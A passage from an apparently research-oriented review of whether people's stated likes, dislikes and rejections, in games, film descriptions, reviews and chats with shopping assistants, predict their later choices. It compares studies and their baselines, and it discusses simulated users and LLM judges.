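Given the dialogue, the models mostly predicted that students would do what they said. Believing every statement would have given the right answer 73% of the time, so the other information available to the models added almost nothing to their accuracy. When the researchers added one invented sentence announcing a decision to rounds that had no such announcement, the models' agreement with the real choice rose from 75% to 98% if the sentence was true and fell to 8% if it was false.

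The students' statements were useful evidence, but the models gave them about twice as much weight as they should have. In 53 rounds, students announced a choice they had not yet made in that game. From the record alone, the models predicted a 13% chance that the students would follow through, and adding the dialogue raised this to 69%. The students followed through 40% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues found that adding a list of what the student had said and then done in each earlier round lowered the prediction in these cases from 69% to 40%, the true rate. The list helped less with students who had already gone back on a statement. The models still predicted that they would cooperate 40% of the time, when the real figure was 29%. A renter's assistant could keep a similar list, with entries such as "said 40 minutes was her limit, then enquired about a flat 50 minutes away".

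This study meets two of the conditions for a fair test, because the students chose after they had talked and the baseline came from their own records. But the researchers varied only which rounds and games the dialogue came from. They didn't remove negative statements separately, and nobody in the game was turning down a suggestion. The students also had a reason to mislead, since a student could win an extra point by promising to cooperate and then defecting. Of the stated decisions, 96% were promises to cooperate. The renter's refusals are probably more reliable than these promises, unless she is bargaining with a landlord's assistant.

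The models were fairly small (9 to 36 billion parameters), ran with reasoning turned off, and had no training on the task. A model trained on such games might learn how often people keep their word.

Students' choices also depended on which agent they were talking to. Each agent had instructions to show one personality trait strongly. Students cooperated in 70.6% of rounds with the agreeable agent and 54.5% with the extraverted one, while the models predicted 64.5% and 63.1%. If something similar happens in shopping, a refusal given to one assistant may be less useful for predicting what the same person would say to another.

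### Adding dislikes to a description

Only one of these studies added negative statements separately. Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*, asked 153 people to describe the films they liked and the films they disliked, in at least 150 characters each. They also named five films they liked and five they disliked. Later they rated 40 films from one to five, including 20 that the researchers had picked at random.

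A 62-billion-parameter version of Google's language model PaLM ranked the films from this information. Each prompt consisted of a description or a list, followed by the words "Then I would also like", and the model scored each film by how probable its title was as the continuation.

People took a median of 67 seconds to describe what they liked, compared with 174 seconds to name five films they liked. Using the descriptions, and with three examples from other people in the prompt, the model scored an NDCG@10 of 0.650 on the random films. The best of four *collaborative filters*, which make predictions from the ratings of people with similar tastes, scored 0.644 using the five liked films.

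Adding dislikes made no meaningful difference. The table shows NDCG@10 without examples in the prompt.

| Information | Random films, likes only | Random films, likes and dislikes | Unseen films, likes only | Unseen films, likes and dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film titles | 0.631 | 0.629 | 0.571 | 0.569 |
| Descriptions | 0.626 | 0.626 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| Both | 0.634 | 0.626 | 0.582 | 0.577 |

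Dislikes alone did no better than ranking the films by popularity.

In the row for descriptions, the scores and their margins of error are identical to three decimal places with and without dislikes on all four sets of films. That would be surprising if the added text changed the model's scores at all, so the row may contain a mistake. The other two rows still support the same conclusion about dislikes, and their scores with and without dislikes differ enough to show that the added text affected the model's output.

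The test could also easily have missed a useful effect of dislikes, because the margins were about 0.03. On the random films, ranking by popularity scored 0.624, and even the likes barely improved on that.

There are other reasons not to treat this result as settling how useful rejections are. One participant liked comedies and wrote that horror films disturbed her when she was alone. A model that knew she liked comedies would probably have ranked horror lower already, so her stated dislike may have added little. In conversation, people object when a suggestion based on their likes doesn't suit them, so the objection is more likely to contain something new. For example, the renter said "too expensive" about a flat that otherwise suited her.

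The scoring method may also have understated how useful the dislikes were. A prompt that lists five horror films as dislikes could still make other horror titles more probable as the next words. Searches that drop the word "not" have the same problem. Current models handle negation better than a 2023 model did, so the experiment is worth repeating.

Participants rated films rather than choosing which to watch. They had not seen 73% of the films, and judged those from a picture and a short plot summary. They gave the ratings after describing their tastes, as the test requires, but the baseline was a list of favourites they typed in on request rather than a log of what they had watched.

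Two other lines of work come close to a proper test. In user studies of critiquing, Li Chen and Pearl Pu let people choose a product with the system's help, then showed them the full catalogue to see whether they would keep their choice. This is a good check on whether critiquing leads to sound decisions, though few later studies of conversational systems have copied it. But it doesn't test whether the critiques would predict another choice. In GATE, a 2023 method, a language model asks people about their preferences and their answers are used to predict their decisions on new cases, which are the right kind of held-out decision. However, the answers mixed likes with dislikes, and there was no behavioural log to compare them with.

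### Reviews and written profiles

Product reviews are a larger source of opinions in people's own words. They differ from dialogue because people write them after buying something and address them to other shoppers. But they contain complaints with reasons, and researchers can use most reviewers' purchase histories as a baseline.

Tsai, Kraft and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLM Reasoning Enhances Personalized Recommender Systems*, gave a language model, PaLM 2-M, four to ten of a person's past Amazon purchases, with the star rating and review for each. The model had to reason about the person's tastes and predict the rating for another product. The researchers included equal numbers of each of the five ratings in the test, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

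| Information about past purchases | Correct, beauty products | Correct, films and television |
|---|---|---|
| Products, ratings and reviews | 37% | 40% |
| Products and ratings | 21% | 28% |
| Products only | 19% | 20% |
| No model: the person's average rating | 25% | 30% |

The reviews made a large difference to this model, but without them it did worse than a simple average of the person's past ratings, so it evidently used the ratings poorly. A recommender trained on many people's ratings would be a much harder baseline to beat, and the reviews might add less to it. Tsai and colleagues also removed whole reviews, so the drop reflects the loss of both complaints and praise. Rerunning the test with only the negative sentences deleted would separate the two.

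Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, compared written profiles of people's preferences with a stronger baseline, a collaborative filter that learned from a record of who had interacted with what. The profiles predicted much better when the system had few interactions to learn from, and they stayed competitive as the histories grew. A language model could also turn each profile into a compact table of readable features that kept most of its predictive value. Simple combinations of profile, table and interaction record gave the best results.

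This is more encouraging than the result from the game, where adding dialogue to past decisions didn't detectably improve predictions. The difference between the tasks may explain this. The students faced the same decision in every round, so their earlier decisions were about as relevant as evidence can be. A shopper's next purchase is usually a different item, and a sentence such as "I like slow films with little dialogue" applies even to items that nobody with a similar history has tried. If so, the renter's objections should help most when she starts searching in a new place, such as another city. But Cruz and colleagues compared whole profiles, so their main results don't show how much of the benefit comes from what people said they disliked.

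Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) recorded 51 people shopping on Amazon over four weeks to build the OPeRA dataset. A browser extension logged their clicks, scrolls and searches, and sometimes prompted them to explain what they had just done. The full dataset has 28,904 actions and 604 explanations. A researcher could compare predictions of the next action made from the log alone with predictions made from the log plus the earlier explanations.

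The test would be small, because only 207 explanations remained for 527 shopping sessions after Wang and colleagues removed noise. The explanations also concern actions people took, so they usually don't cover products that a shopper scrolled past. The extension didn't record the checkout page, so the researchers inferred purchases from clicks on buttons such as "buy now". To collect rejections, the box that collected the explanations could sometimes ask about a product that the shopper had opened and left.

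### Chats linked to later shopping

Two studies from 2026 tracked what real people did after chatting with an assistant. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) used a panel of people who had agreed to share their web browsing and their conversations with assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini. When an answer named a specific product at one of 20 large retailers, the researchers checked whether the person opened that product's page within a day. Their main figures cover answers where the assistant mentioned the store first and the person had not visited that store in the previous week.

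People opened the product's page after 2.07% of these answers, compared with 0.02% on the same weekday two to four weeks earlier. The researchers also allowed for everyone looking at the same popular items. On days when someone opened any product page at the store, 44% saw a product from their own answer, while only 1.5% saw one from a similar answer that somebody else had received. An earlier five-month period gave nearly the same results.

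Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, a company with a commercial interest in showing that assistants influence shoppers. They don't disclose the panel's size, which they treat as commercially sensitive. The repeated result and careful controls strengthen the study, and a human reader who did not know the software's verdicts confirmed 93% of a sample of the matches after an answer. However, the researchers could see visits but not purchases.

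The larger difficulty is that shoppers may have made these visits simply because the assistant mentioned the product. The shopper had named the product earlier in the conversation in only 8% of matches. The same difficulty affects any test of refusals. If the renter says "too expensive" and then views a cheaper flat that the assistant names, her visit may reflect the suggestion as much as her budget. Iannelli and Ai propose choosing at random which of several suitable products an assistant names, which would separate the effect of the suggestion from the shopper's own taste.

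One could still use their data to test rejections by comparing how often people visited products they turned down in the chat with how often they visited products they let pass without comment. If people visit 2% of the products they let pass and 1% of those they reject, a study would need about 2,300 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if every answer came from a different person.

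Retailers' own logs would be a misleading baseline here. After answers that recommended a product or a store, 89% of visits showed no sign of the assistant's link, and 54% followed a web search. The store would record that a shopper arrived by searching for the product's name, but not that she first heard of it in a conversation with the assistant.

In *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied Wendao, an assistant on Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform. They could link the text of its chats to each person's searches, clicks and bookings. About 1.9 million of the 31 million users in their sample had tried the assistant, and the researchers had transcripts for 188,647 of them.

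The topics of the chats corresponded to what people bought. Hotel bookings clustered just after chats about hotels, and bookings for holidays and attractions were relatively more common around chats about attractions. Chats with customer support tended to come after an order. This makes it likely that people were asking about real plans. However, the researchers only described these patterns and did not test whether the chats could predict orders that the rest of the log could not.

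For many users, the chats probably added little about which kind of product they wanted. People who moved back and forth between chat and search for the same trip made an average of 150 hotel searches, and a platform could already tell from those searches that they wanted a hotel. It is less clear whether the chat would help predict the particular hotel, though an objection such as "too far from the station" might.

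There may not be many such objections. The median session had a single request, so at least half the sessions contained no reply to anything the assistant said. The median message was eight characters long, which in Chinese is a short phrase. Even so, a fair test needs transcripts, logs and later purchases from the same people, and Yan and colleagues describe data of this kind. The remaining step would be to find the sessions with a refusal and compare predictions made with and without the refusals.

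### What simulated users can and cannot show

Because such data are hard to get, many researchers test their methods on simulated users, whose refusals and later choices usually come from the same hidden profile. When such a user rejects a home as "too expensive", price is the real reason, whereas a person might say this when they actually disliked the dark bedroom. ReSHAPE's simulated user also keeps the same preferences throughout. Adding feedback from simulated users like these will therefore improve the predictions of any method that interprets it correctly, whether or not feedback from people would.

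Simulations are still useful for comparing how much different methods learn from the same feedback, and for measuring how quickly a method recovers a preference that the researchers know in advance. Failures are particularly informative, because a method that can't learn from a patient, truthful and consistent user is unlikely to learn from a real one. Researchers can also make the simulated user less reliable, for example by having it act against 27% of its statements, as the students did in the game, and see which methods still work. But that percentage has to be measured in real people, and it may well be different for people looking for a flat.

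In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) measured how closely simulated shoppers resemble real ones. At Google, they collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants looked for clothes and shoes as if shopping for themselves. About a fifth of the conversations were with an assistant designed to misread keywords, dwell on trivia and search the catalogue poorly. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and recorded how satisfied or frustrated they had felt at each turn.

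The researchers then built three simulated shoppers from Google's Gemini models. The first received only written instructions. The second also received the three most similar real conversations at every turn. The third was trained on the real conversations.

None of the three produced conversations that could pass for real ones. A classifier trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones was right 99% of the time, and a simpler version that looked only at single words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time. The simulations can still be useful, since a simulated shopper can phrase things oddly but accept and reject the right items. However, a complaint detector trained on simulated wording may work less well on real messages.

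A more relevant test was whether the simulated shoppers reacted realistically to an assistant unlike those they had learned from. The researchers gave two of the shoppers examples only from the good assistant, then had them talk to the bad one. Both became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, much as real people did. The shopper given only written instructions reacted less realistically. Simulations based on real conversations are therefore a better way to test whether a new assistant will annoy people than simulations based on written instructions alone.

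The simulation covers only what people type in the chat. Meshi and colleagues had no record of what participants later bought, so a simulated shopper built from these data could imitate how people turn down a pair of shoes but not how often they come back and buy them. The researchers tested only one kind of bad assistant, and people might have reacted differently to one that was merely repetitive or too talkative.

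Their data also show a problem with using an LLM judge in place of a later choice. They asked a language model and a group of human readers to estimate how satisfied each shopper had been, then used Kendall's tau (0 for unrelated rankings, 1 for identical ones) to compare the estimates with what the shoppers reported.

| Comparison | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Language model and shopper | 0.165 | 0.168 |
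| Human readers and shopper | 0.155 | 0.12 |
| Language model and human readers | 0.579 | 0.485 |

The model's judgments matched the readers' far more closely than either matched the shopper's own. High agreement between an LLM judge and human annotators may therefore show only that both form the same impression as outsiders. Neither could infer very well from the transcript how the shopper had felt, so they probably could not predict what she would do a week later.

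### Results side by side

The table covers the studies that compared what people said with a later rating, choice or visit. In the last column, "no" means the researchers did not test negative statements separately from other statements.

| Study | Signal | Outcome | Baseline | Result | Negative statements tested separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Dialogue before each round of a game | Cooperating or defecting | Earlier decisions by the same players | AUC of 0.80 for decisions, 0.70 for dialogue and 0.79 for both | No |
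| Sanner and colleagues | Descriptions of films people like and dislike | Ratings of 40 films, most of them unseen | The same prompts without dislikes; collaborative filters using five liked films | Likes matched the filters; dislikes added nothing meaningful | Yes |
| Tsai and colleagues | Reviews of past purchases | Rating of another product | The same purchases and ratings without reviews | 37% correct with reviews and 21% without (beauty); 40% and 28% (films and television) | No |
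| Cruz and colleagues | Written preference profiles | Preferences for items | Collaborative filter using interaction histories | Text much better with short histories; combinations best overall | No |
| Iannelli and Ai | Products that assistants recommended | Visits to the product's page within a day | The same people's visits in earlier weeks | 2.07% compared with 0.02% | No |
| Yan and colleagues | Topics of chats with a travel assistant | Type of product ordered | None | Topics lined up with orders; no test of prediction | No |
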